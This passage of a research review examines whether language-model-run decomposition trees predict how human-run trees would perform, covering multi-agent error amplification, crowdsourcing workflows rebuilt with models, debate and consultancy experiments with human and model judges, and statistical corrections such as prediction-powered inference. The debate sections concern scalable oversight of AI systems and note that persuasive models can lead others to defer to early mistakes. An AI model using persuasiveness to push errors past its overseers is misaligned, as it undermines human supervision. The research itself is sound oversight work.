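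Workers at the same level of a tree can also spread mistakes to one another if they see each other's answers. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no error correction, while small models stayed more independent. The paper argues that capable models give more persuasive reasons, which makes others defer to an early mistake. When workers vote, it therefore seems safer to collect every answer before any worker sees the rest.

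### What "17 times more errors" means

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, giving each the same total computing budget. They report that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure how much errors were amplified, not how often the teams failed.

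These figures come from an analysis of the text the agents produced, and they estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents. Under the simple model at the start of this section, four sub-tasks can multiply the chance of failure by at most four, so 17.2 must measure something else.

The difference in task failure rates was much smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63.0% and teams with an orchestrator on 53.7%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for factors such as efficiency, the amplification figure was not a statistically significant predictor of performance.

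A program joined the independent teams' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is evidence against combining answers unchecked, but not for or against majority voting.

The kind of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, adding an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research regulations, company filings and operations separately. On planning tasks in Minecraft, adding an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents succeeded only 17.0% of the time.

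In the Minecraft traces, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Every extra hand-over used some of the budget and created another chance for a mistake.

Mixing different models may make their errors more independent, but weaker models also make more errors. On a web-browsing benchmark, teams with an orchestrator and a mixture of stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

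### When further splitting stops helping

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, analyse how many steps are best. They treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers, and argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d). Here d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs. A model can instead make n smaller choices, each among m options, with mⁿ = N. If the errors of the steps add up, the total is proportional to:

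n × m^(2/d)

With 4,096 possible answers and d = 4, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the formula gives:

| Steps | Options at each step | Error compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 2 | 64 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 19% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% |
| 6 | 4 | 19% |
| 12 | 2 | 27% |

The first split helps a lot. After four steps, each choice is easy, and further steps mostly add chances for error. In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 7 in this example. For a small question, even the first split can do harm. With only four possible answers, two yes-or-no steps would have 41% higher error than one direct choice.

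The formula explains why there is a best depth, but it would be hard to use for planning a tree. The best number of options rises from about 7 when d is 4 to about 22,000 when d is 20, and d is difficult to measure for a language model. The analysis also concerns a single model reasoning in steps, so it leaves out the effort of explaining a sub-question to a worker who can't see the rest of the problem.

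This result differs from MAKER's, where the smallest possible steps worked best, because Nadgir and colleagues assume that no step corrects an earlier one. Splitting a task further loses little accuracy when voting can remove nearly all the error from each small step. But if errors are shared or answers are hard to compare, errors accumulate and a shallower tree is better.

Better models also change the best depth. If a model answers a question directly with a 5% error rate, a tree of ten nodes that must all be right needs an error rate of about 0.5% per node to match it. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold comes from their benchmarks and budgets, but it suggests that a split that helped an older model should be retested when a better one replaces it.

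## Running the same workflow with people and with models

The most direct way to find out whether a model can stand in for a person is to run the same workflow with each and compare the results. If the same design works best for both, the model results are enough to choose between two ways to split a question, even when the scores are far apart. Using them to decide whether a tree of people would be reliable enough to use requires models to score about as well as people would.

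### Crowdsourcing workflows rebuilt with models

Crowdsourcing researchers were dividing large tasks among online workers long before language models could do the work, so there were many tested workflows to copy. Early comparisons of models and crowd workers mostly used single small tasks. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) described the effect of models on whole workflows as a research gap.

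In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had students rebuild six crowdsourcing workflows with language models as a course assignment. The models could do some of the crowd workers' jobs. Success depended on the skills each sub-task required, how the sub-task was presented to the model, and how well the student building the workflow understood what models can do. Some of the difference between the crowd's results and the models' results therefore came from differences between the students.

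Three of the students' versions were designed to shorten text, and they had mixed results compared with a single prompt that asked for a shorter text. Both approaches used a model, so the comparison can't show whether models predict what a crowd would do.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, rebuilt three workflows with GPT-3.5 and had some published crowd results to compare them with. One was Soylent, which shortens text in three steps:

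1. Find: several workers mark passages that could be shorter. A passage goes to the next step if at least two workers choose it.
2. Fix: other workers rewrite those passages.
3. Verify: a third group votes out any rewrite that is ungrammatical or changes the meaning.

On the five texts from Soylent's original evaluation, the crowd edited 42 phrases and 12 whole sentences, while the model edited 12 phrases and 36 whole sentences. The totals were similar (54 and 48), but the model's edits were much larger. The model took under two minutes per run on average, compared with 44 minutes to 8 hours for the crowd.

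Some faults appeared with both people and models. The crowd shortened texts only to 78% to 90% of their original length, and the model version also did badly when the target was much shorter. Both versions contained abrupt transitions because workers edited parts of the text separately. Problems caused by how a workflow divides the text seem the most likely to carry over from models to people.

However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to change the workflows. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed shortening phrases that weren't in the text, or altered quotations, so they added programs to check for both errors. They also divided the Find and Fix steps into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting.

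The other two workflows needed similar changes. Cascade sorts a list of items into categories. Crowd workers received eight items at a time, but the model received one because it tended to lump items together. In Mechanical Novel, workers improve a short story by repeatedly suggesting changes and making them. The crowd voted for the best suggestion. The model often produced generic suggestions such as "Add more detail to the story", so the researchers added three extra checks, which removed nearly half of its suggestions.

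Different people give different answers to the same question, whereas GPT-3.5 needed differently worded prompts to produce much variety. Giving a model exactly the instructions written for people may make it look worse than it is, but rewriting them changes the workflow as well as the worker. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably need fewer changes to the prompts.

Only Soylent gives a direct comparison with a crowd, and it covers just five texts. Cascade's crowd sorted different lists from the ones the model sorted. For Mechanical Novel, 200 crowd workers compared the model workflow's stories with stories from a single prompt and preferred the workflow's by 112 votes to 88, but the vote included no crowd-written stories. We can predict some faults of a human-run workflow from these case studies, but they don't establish how good its output would be or which of several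 designs would work best.

### Which human baseline?

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, suspected that earlier studies had compared models with badly run crowds. They hired 415 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to label 3,177 sentence segments from 200 scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Twenty workers labelled each segment in a basic web interface, and another twenty labelled it in an advanced one with colour coding and a time lock to discourage rushing. GPT-4 received the same written instructions.

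The researchers checked the work after every batch and barred workers who did badly. They then combined the labels in several ways, including majority vote and one-coin Dawid–Skene, which estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with everyone else's and gives reliable workers more weight. The table shows how often the combined labels matched those of a biomedical expert.

| How the labels were combined | Basic interface | Advanced interface |
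|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all workers | 47.7% | 44.2% |
| Majority vote, without barred workers | 52.2% | 49.0% |
| Weighted by reliability, all workers | 66.3% | 51.7% |
| Weighted by reliability, without barred workers | 67.1% | 81.5% |

GPT-4 scored 83.6%, which was either 2 or 39 points higher than the crowd workers, depending on how the researchers handled the workers' labels. A computer scientist who knew the labelling scheme well scored 85.9%.

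Which interface did better also depends on how the workers' answers were filtered and combined. The basic interface did better under a majority vote, but the advanced one did far better when answers were weighted and the barred workers were excluded. GPT-4 ran in only one main design, so the study can't test whether results with models predict how designs rank with people. It does show that the human ranking can change with a decision made after all the work is finished. "Human performance" on a tree therefore has to refer to particular people and a particular way of recruiting them, filtering them and combining their answers.

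People still improved accuracy in some cases. When He and colleagues counted GPT-4 as one more worker, the best combined accuracy rose to 87.5%. The crowd was better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at the other labels. But only 2 of the 16 combinations of interface and method beat GPT-4 alone. The crowd also cost about $17 per abstract for 40 workers, compared with $0.61 for ten runs of GPT-4.

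### Human and model judges in the same debates

In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less picks one. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Like a worker at a node, the judge must decide something important from a short text. Debate also allows a cleaner comparison between people and models than a rebuilt crowd workflow does, because both can read the same transcript.

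In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. Software marked which of their quotations were genuine. In the alternative, called consultancy, one expert argued for a single answer, and the judge's side could ask questions. The expert's answer was wrong half the time. The human judges were 21 people selected from 30 after training, and the main model judge was GPT-4 Turbo.

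| Help the judge received | People | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Results with the model judge correctly predicted how the three designs would rank with human judges, but not the score of any design. Debate improved on no help by 28 points for both kinds of judge. Consultancy improved on no help by 18 points for people but only 6 for the model, so the model results badly underestimated its benefit to people.

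A simple correction would therefore have failed. Adding the 12-point difference measured without help to the model's consultancy score would have predicted 66% for people, who actually scored 78%. (A later section covers statistical corrections that use some human results from every design.) Khan and colleagues had also selected people who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, so a less carefully selected group might have scored closer to the model.

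Replacing the debaters can matter as much as replacing the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared human debaters with GPT-4 on the same kind of reading task, with people as judges. When the human debaters were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Debate showed no benefit with GPT-4 debaters, so an experiment with model debaters would then have led to the wrong conclusion about debates between people. Khan and colleagues got good results from model debaters soon afterwards.

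### What an all-model study can add

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in every role. They tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Their four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater. The experiments took about 5 million model calls, whereas Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their test phase.

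Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. This agrees with the human result and extends it to mathematics, logic and questions about images, where nobody had compared the two methods with human judges. Judges also did better with debate than without help when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over answering without help.

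It is unclear whether human judges would show the same lack of advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges' training prepared them better for answering direct questions than for judging debates. If so, debate would look less useful with model judges than with human ones. The researchers called for studies with people to test this.

Later studies give partial answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people in protocols related to consultancy and found a pattern of effects similar to the one Kenton and colleagues found with weaker judges. Overall, the people were less accurate than the model advising them would have been alone.

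Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o supplied the arguments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Model judges scored 69.8% after a debate, almost exactly the human level. Giving the models personas based on different kinds of people should have made them more like the human judges, but when Rahman and colleagues did this, the models' accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human level. The close match without personas may therefore have been partly luck.

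An average can also hide differences between people. In consultancy, accuracy fell by 7.5 points among people with mainstream views and rose by 5 points among sceptical people. A model could match the overall human score without reproducing either change.

### When the model already knows the answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared 507 people with eight judge models on 100 questions about science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater. The researchers chose topics that few people know well, and arranged the groups so that about half of the people began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The table compares people with six of the models, before and after they read a debate.

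| Judge | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In consultancy, people's accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Claude ended up a little more accurate after debate than after consultancy, as people did. But an experimenter with only Claude's results would probably have concluded that debate does harm, although it clearly helped people.

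Much of this difference must come from what the judges knew beforehand. People had a lot to learn from a debate, while most of the models could already answer at least 85% of the questions. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge couldn't have known the stories' details without reading them, which may be why the model's results there followed the human ones more closely. (The model judge scored 48% without help, about the same as guessing.)

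Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' head start by instructing half the judges to hold the true general belief and the other half to hold the false one. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, which is closer to the human result. But GPT-5.2, which had gained the most without these instructions, now gained only 1 point, and Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve.

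Giving a model the same starting score as people is not enough to make it respond to evidence as they do. Among the Claude judges instructed to hold false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. A model may treat that instruction as a position to defend, whereas a person with a mistaken belief usually hasn't been told to keep it.

The same experiments suggest that models can also predict how different ways of combining several judges will rank. Each judge read the debate, and the group then voted or discussed it. The Claude judges worked in panels of three.

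| Method | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 55.3% |
| Simple vote | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Discussion without a required consensus | 62.2% | 50.0% |

The order is the same in both columns, although several of the differences are too small to be reliable. Discussion did not improve on the judgments that either people or Claude had made after reading the debate. When the Claude panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell to 44.0%. Carro and colleagues did not run that version with people.

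### Agreement without the same scores

Many other studies compare model judges with people by measuring how often they agree. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which had models and people rate debate speeches, some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Such a model could be useful for choosing the better of two speeches but misleading about whether a speech is good enough.

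How good a model looks also depends on how much people agree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On one dataset, the best model judge's agreement with people was 0.753, well below the 0.920 between people. On a second dataset, the best model scored only 0.620, but this was above the human figure of 0.562 because people agreed much less there.

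### Hired people who use models

All these comparisons assume that the human workers do the work themselves. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by asking MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise model-written text, ran it on the workers' summaries, and concluded that machines were already producing a large part of the text that researchers collect from crowds.

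More recent figures depend heavily on which platform the workers come from. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes running the same five-minute survey on two platforms, with American participants who had approval rates above 98%.

| Platform | Participants | Flagged for using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |

About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may not have been separate people. The small samples and possible detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

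Like edited drafts, copied answers make a model look better at predicting people than it is. If people working alone would agree with the model at 70% of nodes, measured agreement rises to about 72% when 8% of workers copy its answers, and to about 95% when 83.7% do. In the second case, the experimenter is mostly comparing the model with itself.

Even a low rate of model use among workers matters in a tree, because many people contribute to one answer. If 8% of the worker pool uses models, a tree with ten workers has a 57% chance of including at least one who does, and a tree with a hundred workers would include about eight.

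This problem probably had little effect on the labels that He and colleagues collected on MTurk in 2023. Most individual workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five labels. They would have done far better by copying GPT-4. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues recruited their human judges on Prolific, where the risk seems much lower but is not zero.

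Older human results, such as Soylent's, avoid this problem because they were collected before a model could have done the work for the crowd. But old datasets may be in a model's training data, as He and colleagues pointed out, so they used papers published after GPT-4's training data ended. Avoiding both problems requires new questions and people working under some supervision, which is expensive. Ought ran its sessions in much this way.

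### The missing comparison: a deep tree

Almost none of these experiments used a deep tree. In He and colleagues' study, workers labelled text in a single step. A debate has several rounds, but the judge makes one decision at the end. Soylent has three steps in a fixed order, and Mechanical Novel repeats a fixed loop five times.

No published experiment appears to have had people and models each run the same deep, recursive tree on the same questions, although one may exist. The survey by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues covered 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on chains of model calls. It included systems of both kinds in which workers divide a task as they go. But the three workflows they rebuilt had mostly fixed steps, and they noted that nobody knew how well models could judge whether a sub-task was suitable for another model.

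The book-summarising project of Wu and colleagues at OpenAI came closest in scale. Their general procedure uses one function to decide whether to split a task and another to answer it. The first function returns one sub-task at a time, so that a later sub-task can depend on an earlier answer. In principle, either a person or a model could perform each function, as a matched experiment would require. But people worked only on single nodes and never summarised a whole book through the tree, so there is no human result to compare with the model's.

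Ought ran decomposition workflows with people in its Mosaic sessions and later with language models in ICE. But the Mosaic participants finished too few questions to provide much of a comparison for a new run on models.

Results from single steps are a poor substitute for running the whole workflow, because options that rank the same way with models as with people can rank differently once steps depend on one another. The scores from Khan and colleagues can illustrate this for a designer choosing between one consultancy and two debates that must both come out right. If errors are independent, two debates would succeed 77% of the time with human judges (0.88 × 0.88), and one consultancy 78%. With the model judge, two debates would succeed 58% of the time and one consultancy 54%. A designer relying on the model's results would choose the two debates, although with human judges they would be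 slightly worse and probably cost more.

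## Estimating human-run results from many model runs and a few human ones

People can usually run only a few dozen trees, because each takes hours of work, while a model can run thousands. Fifty human trees give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of how often a tree of people would be right. The estimate from two thousand model trees is precise, but it measures how often models are right, which may differ from how often people are. Statisticians have developed ways to combine the two samples, using the small human one to correct the estimate from the large model one.

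### Prediction-powered inference

The basic method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Applied to trees, it has three steps:

1. Choose n questions at random from a large set. Have people run a tree on each, and have the model run one too. These are the paired questions.
2. Run the model alone on N further questions from the same set, and calculate its accuracy there.
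3. Add the difference between human and model accuracy on the paired questions.

estimate = model accuracy on the N questions + (human accuracy − model accuracy on the n questions)

Suppose the model gets 36 of 50 paired questions right (72%) and people get 29 right (58%). The model then gets 70% of 2,000 further questions right. The estimate for people is 70% + (58% − 72%) = 56%. This is slightly below the 58% that people scored because the model did slightly better on the paired questions than on the rest, which suggests that the paired questions were a little easier.

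The model can be more or less accurate than people. If it scores 14 points too high on average, the correction subtracts those 14 points. The gain in precision depends on whether the model tends to succeed on the same questions as people.

To see this, suppose people and the model are each right half the time. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each has a variance of 0.25. The standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's error, is √(0.25/50) for the human trees alone, or about 7.1 percentage points. For the corrected estimate, it is:

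√( variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model / N )

If the correlation between paired outcomes is ρ, the variance of the difference is 0.5 × (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.1/50 + 0.25/2,000), or about 4.6 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it is √(0.35/50 + 0.25/2,000), or about 8.4 points, so the designer would get a more precise estimate from the human runs alone. In this example, the model runs improve the estimate only if the correlation is above about 0.51.

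Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the model data a weight, λ:

estimate = human accuracy on the n questions + λ × (model accuracy on the N questions − model accuracy on the n questions)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model runs. In this example, the best λ is about 0.78 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.29 for a correlation of 0.3.

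| Correlation | Questions where people and model are both right or both wrong | Human data alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 7.1 points | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.3 | 65% | 7.1 points | 8.4 points | 6.8 points |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. With plenty of model runs, the number of human results needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between model and human results. A correlation of 0.8 therefore saves about 64% of the human-run trees, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only about 9%.

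Extra model runs soon stop helping much. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best λ, model runs on 200 further questions would lower the standard error to 4.9 points, 2,000 would lower it to 4.3, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 4.2. To get below that, the designer needs either more human trees or a model whose successes and failures better match people's.

A correlation of 0.8 may be impossible to achieve, because human trees vary too. Suppose two groups of people run trees on the same questions, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of each question's chance of success would have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with the outcome of a single human tree. Running the model several times on each question and using the share of correct runs can remove some of the model's randomness, but not the variation between people.

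### When the correction is valid

The paired questions have to be a random sample of the questions the designer cares about, and the model has to be independent of them. If the designer repairs the prompts by studying the 50 paired questions, as in *Iterated Decomposition*, the model's errors on those questions will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small for the other 2,000. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* and show with house-price data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

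Very small human samples are also a problem because, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out, the same human results have to supply both the human average and the estimate of how useful the model is. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.14 for 50 human trees and 0.35 for 10. Right-or-wrong outcomes are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

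### Mixed subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon applied prediction-powered inference to behavioural experiments and called the approach a mixed subjects design. People take part in each version of an experiment, and a language model predicts many more responses. According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, researchers can use the framework to work out how many extra people the model data are equivalent to and how best to divide a budget between people and model runs.

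Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13% in effective sample size. For a simple average, the formula above would give that gain at a correlation of about 0.35. Whether a tree gets a factual question right may be easier to predict than a moral choice, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation for deep trees.

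van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, work through a budget of $5,000, with human responses at $5 each and predictions at one cent. Their software recommends spending $4,850 on 970 people and only $150 on predictions. This should reduce the standard error from 0.0595, for 1,000 people and no model, to 0.0431. The gain is large because the example uses artificial predictions that closely follow the human outcomes. But even with such good predictions, 97% of the money goes to people.

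A mixed subjects design lets a researcher draw a conclusion about the population that the human participants represent, such as "version A raises people's accuracy by 5 to 15 points". The next experiment still needs human participants, because the correction may be different there.

### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test asks whether a model could replace one of the people who label a set of items. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

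1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of wins and ties is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

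Because of the allowance ε, a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. For example, if ε is 0.1, a model with a share of 80% can pass against an annotator with a share of 85%, given enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and nine of the datasets had at least one model that passed. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It compares agreement within all-human panels with agreement after a model's answer replaces one person's. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

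This version suits trees better because different workers usually see different workspaces. If three people each spend five minutes per workspace on 100 workspaces, the test takes 25 hours of human work, much less than a set of complete trees would take.

Passing the test justifies using the model in place of an annotator on more items of the same kind, but it doesn't show that figures calculated from the model's labels will be right. In a simulation cited by Hullman and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the labelling errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

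Passing the test at single nodes also doesn't show that a model-run tree will behave like a human-run one. The model, like an imitator trained on traces, may reach workspaces that people would never have produced and that the test didn't cover.

### Counting trees as observations

Fifty trees with 40 nodes each contain 2,000 nodes but only 50 root answers. The standard error is 7.1 points, but treating the nodes as 2,000 independent results would give 1.1. Nodes in the same tree aren't independent because they share a question, and one bad split near the top can spoil all the work below it.

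Even whole trees may not be independent. If the same ten people work on all 50, one person's misunderstanding can affect many trees. Reusing stored answers across trees causes the same problem. Using new workers and an empty store for each tree would avoid this but cost more. Otherwise, the calculation has to group trees that share workers or stored answers.

Running a model 40 times on each of 50 questions gives 2,000 runs but still only 50 questions, so the repeated runs can't show whether those questions were unusually easy.

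### Unfinished trees

Ought found that many human-run trees never finish. The unfinished ones are probably harder than average. Suppose people start 50 trees, finish 30 and get 21 (70%) of those right. The model gets 80% of the same 30 questions right, but only 60% of the full set. Prediction-powered inference then estimates that people would get 60% + (70% − 80%) = 50% of the full set right.

That seems more plausible than 70%, but it depends on the gap between people and the model being the same for finished and unfinished trees. With unlimited time, people might have got only 10% of the unfinished questions right, compared with 30% for the model. Their true accuracy would then be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. The finished trees would not reveal this error. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of a missing result depends on the result itself, estimates from human data alone and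 from the corrected methods are both biased.

One solution is to decide in advance to count a tree as failed if it does not finish within a fixed budget. Every tree then has an outcome, and people in this example succeed on 21 out of 50, or 42%. This measures how often people succeed within the budget, which may be what a designer needs to know. The budget should limit working time, not calendar time, since the wait for people to become available has little to do with the design.

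### From shallow trees to deep ones

A correction measured on small trees, which people can finish, may not hold for large ones, because small differences between the model and people at each node accumulate. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) warns more generally that a model's success in matching people on some tasks is not enough evidence that it will match them on related ones.

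Suppose a person is right at 98% of nodes and the model at 99%, errors are independent, and every node must be right.

| Nodes in the tree | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 points |

Subtracting the 4.7 points measured on small trees from the model's 60.5% would give an estimate of 55.8% for people, almost 20 points too high. A designer could instead extrapolate from the error rates at each node, but workers at parent nodes correct some errors and build on others, so that estimate could also be far off.

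A better approach is to include some deep trees in the human sample, because weighting can't make up for having none. People might run 40 shallow trees and 10 deep ones, and the designer would weight the results to match the mix in the full set of questions. The estimate for deep trees would be imprecise, but it would be based on human runs of deep trees.

### Predicting accuracy and choosing between designs

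A designer often needs to know only which of two tree designs people would run better. A model that always scores 12 points below people gives a poor direct estimate of their accuracy, but it still ranks the designs correctly because the 12-point gap cancels when the designer subtracts one score from the other. The gap doesn't cancel if one design helps the model more than it helps people, as happened with debate and consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

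The best way to compare two designs is to have people run both on the same questions, with different workers for each design so that nobody remembers the answers. Chen and colleagues show that the relevant correlation is then between design A's advantage over design B when people run them and its advantage when the model runs them. This correlation can be very different from the one between human and model accuracy.

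As an extreme example, suppose both designs succeed on 45% of questions and both fail on another 45%, whether people or models run them. On the remaining 10%, exactly one design works, but which one works for people is unrelated to which one works for the model. For each design, the correlation between human and model outcomes is 0.9, so model runs are excellent for estimating its accuracy. But the difference between the two designs' outcomes in human runs has zero correlation with the same difference in model runs, so model runs don't help in choosing between the designs.

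Detecting a small advantage also takes many human trees. Suppose when people run both designs, A alone succeeds on 20% of questions and B alone on 10%, giving A a 10-point advantage. The table shows how many paired questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, if the model also answers 2,000 further questions.

| Correlation between the differences | Paired questions | Human trees |
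|---|---|---|
| No model data | 228 | 456 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 420 |
| 0.8 | 89 | 178 |

If people instead ran the two designs on different questions, with accuracies of 55% and 45%, they would need nearly 780 trees. Using the same questions for both designs therefore saves about 320 trees, even without any model runs. Even the best case in the table, 178 trees, would take almost 1,800 hours at ten hours of work per tree.

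A cheaper plan is to have the model try many designs and have people test only the most promising. Hullman and colleagues consider this a reasonable use of models in exploratory research, but they cite evidence that models find too many differences. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. In another set of tests, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were smaller effects.

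A large difference between designs in model-run trees is therefore a better reason to test the designs with people than a small difference. If a model ranks ten designs and people run only the top two, the human results can show which of those two is better, but not whether people would have done better with one of the other eight.

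## What a model-run tree shows about a tree of people

Nobody can run HCH, the unlimited tree in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can get help in the same way. Evidence about it has to come from trees that can be run. Small human trees have far too few nodes. Replacing the people with models allows thousands of nodes, but the results then come from a different kind of worker. The statistical methods of the previous section don't solve this problem, because they need human results from trees of the size in question.

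Christiano, who introduced HCH in 2016, called it the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. He also defined a buildable version, in which an algorithm predicts what a person would say after putting sub-questions to the same algorithm. This version can't be more capable than the algorithm, and he guessed that it would probably be less capable. A tree of prompted models differs from both versions because its workers aren't predicting what a person would say.

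HCH is supposed to answer hard questions and to keep the good intentions of the person it copies, so we need to ask how much the success or failure of a model-run tree should change our expectations about each.

### An argument that success carries over

Suppose people and a model work through the same split of the same question. The strongest argument for transfer has two premises:

- **Dominance:** in every workspace, a person's answer is at least as good as the model's.
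- **Monotonicity:** a parent that receives better sub-answers never gives a worse answer.

Let H(q, s) be a person's answer to question q given sub-answers s, and M(q, s) the model's. Let s_H be the sub-answers that come up from the human tree and s_M those from the model tree. Leaves have no sub-answers, so dominance alone makes the human leaves at least as good. One level up:

H(q, s_H) ≥ H(q, s_M) ≥ M(q, s_M)

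Monotonicity gives the left-hand inequality and dominance gives the right-hand one. Repeating this step at each level up to the root shows that if the model tree gets the right answer, the human tree does too. The proof also works with M(q, s_H) as the middle term, so at each node it is enough for either the person or the model to be monotonic.

The argument holds only if the task is split the same way for people and models. If people choose their own sub-questions, s_H and s_M answer different questions and nobody can say which set is better. The value of a sub-question also depends on the worker who receives it. One about second derivatives is useful if that worker knows calculus and wastes the budget otherwise. The argument therefore suits a system like OpenAI's book summariser, where a program made every split, much better than a system in which the model decides what to delegate.

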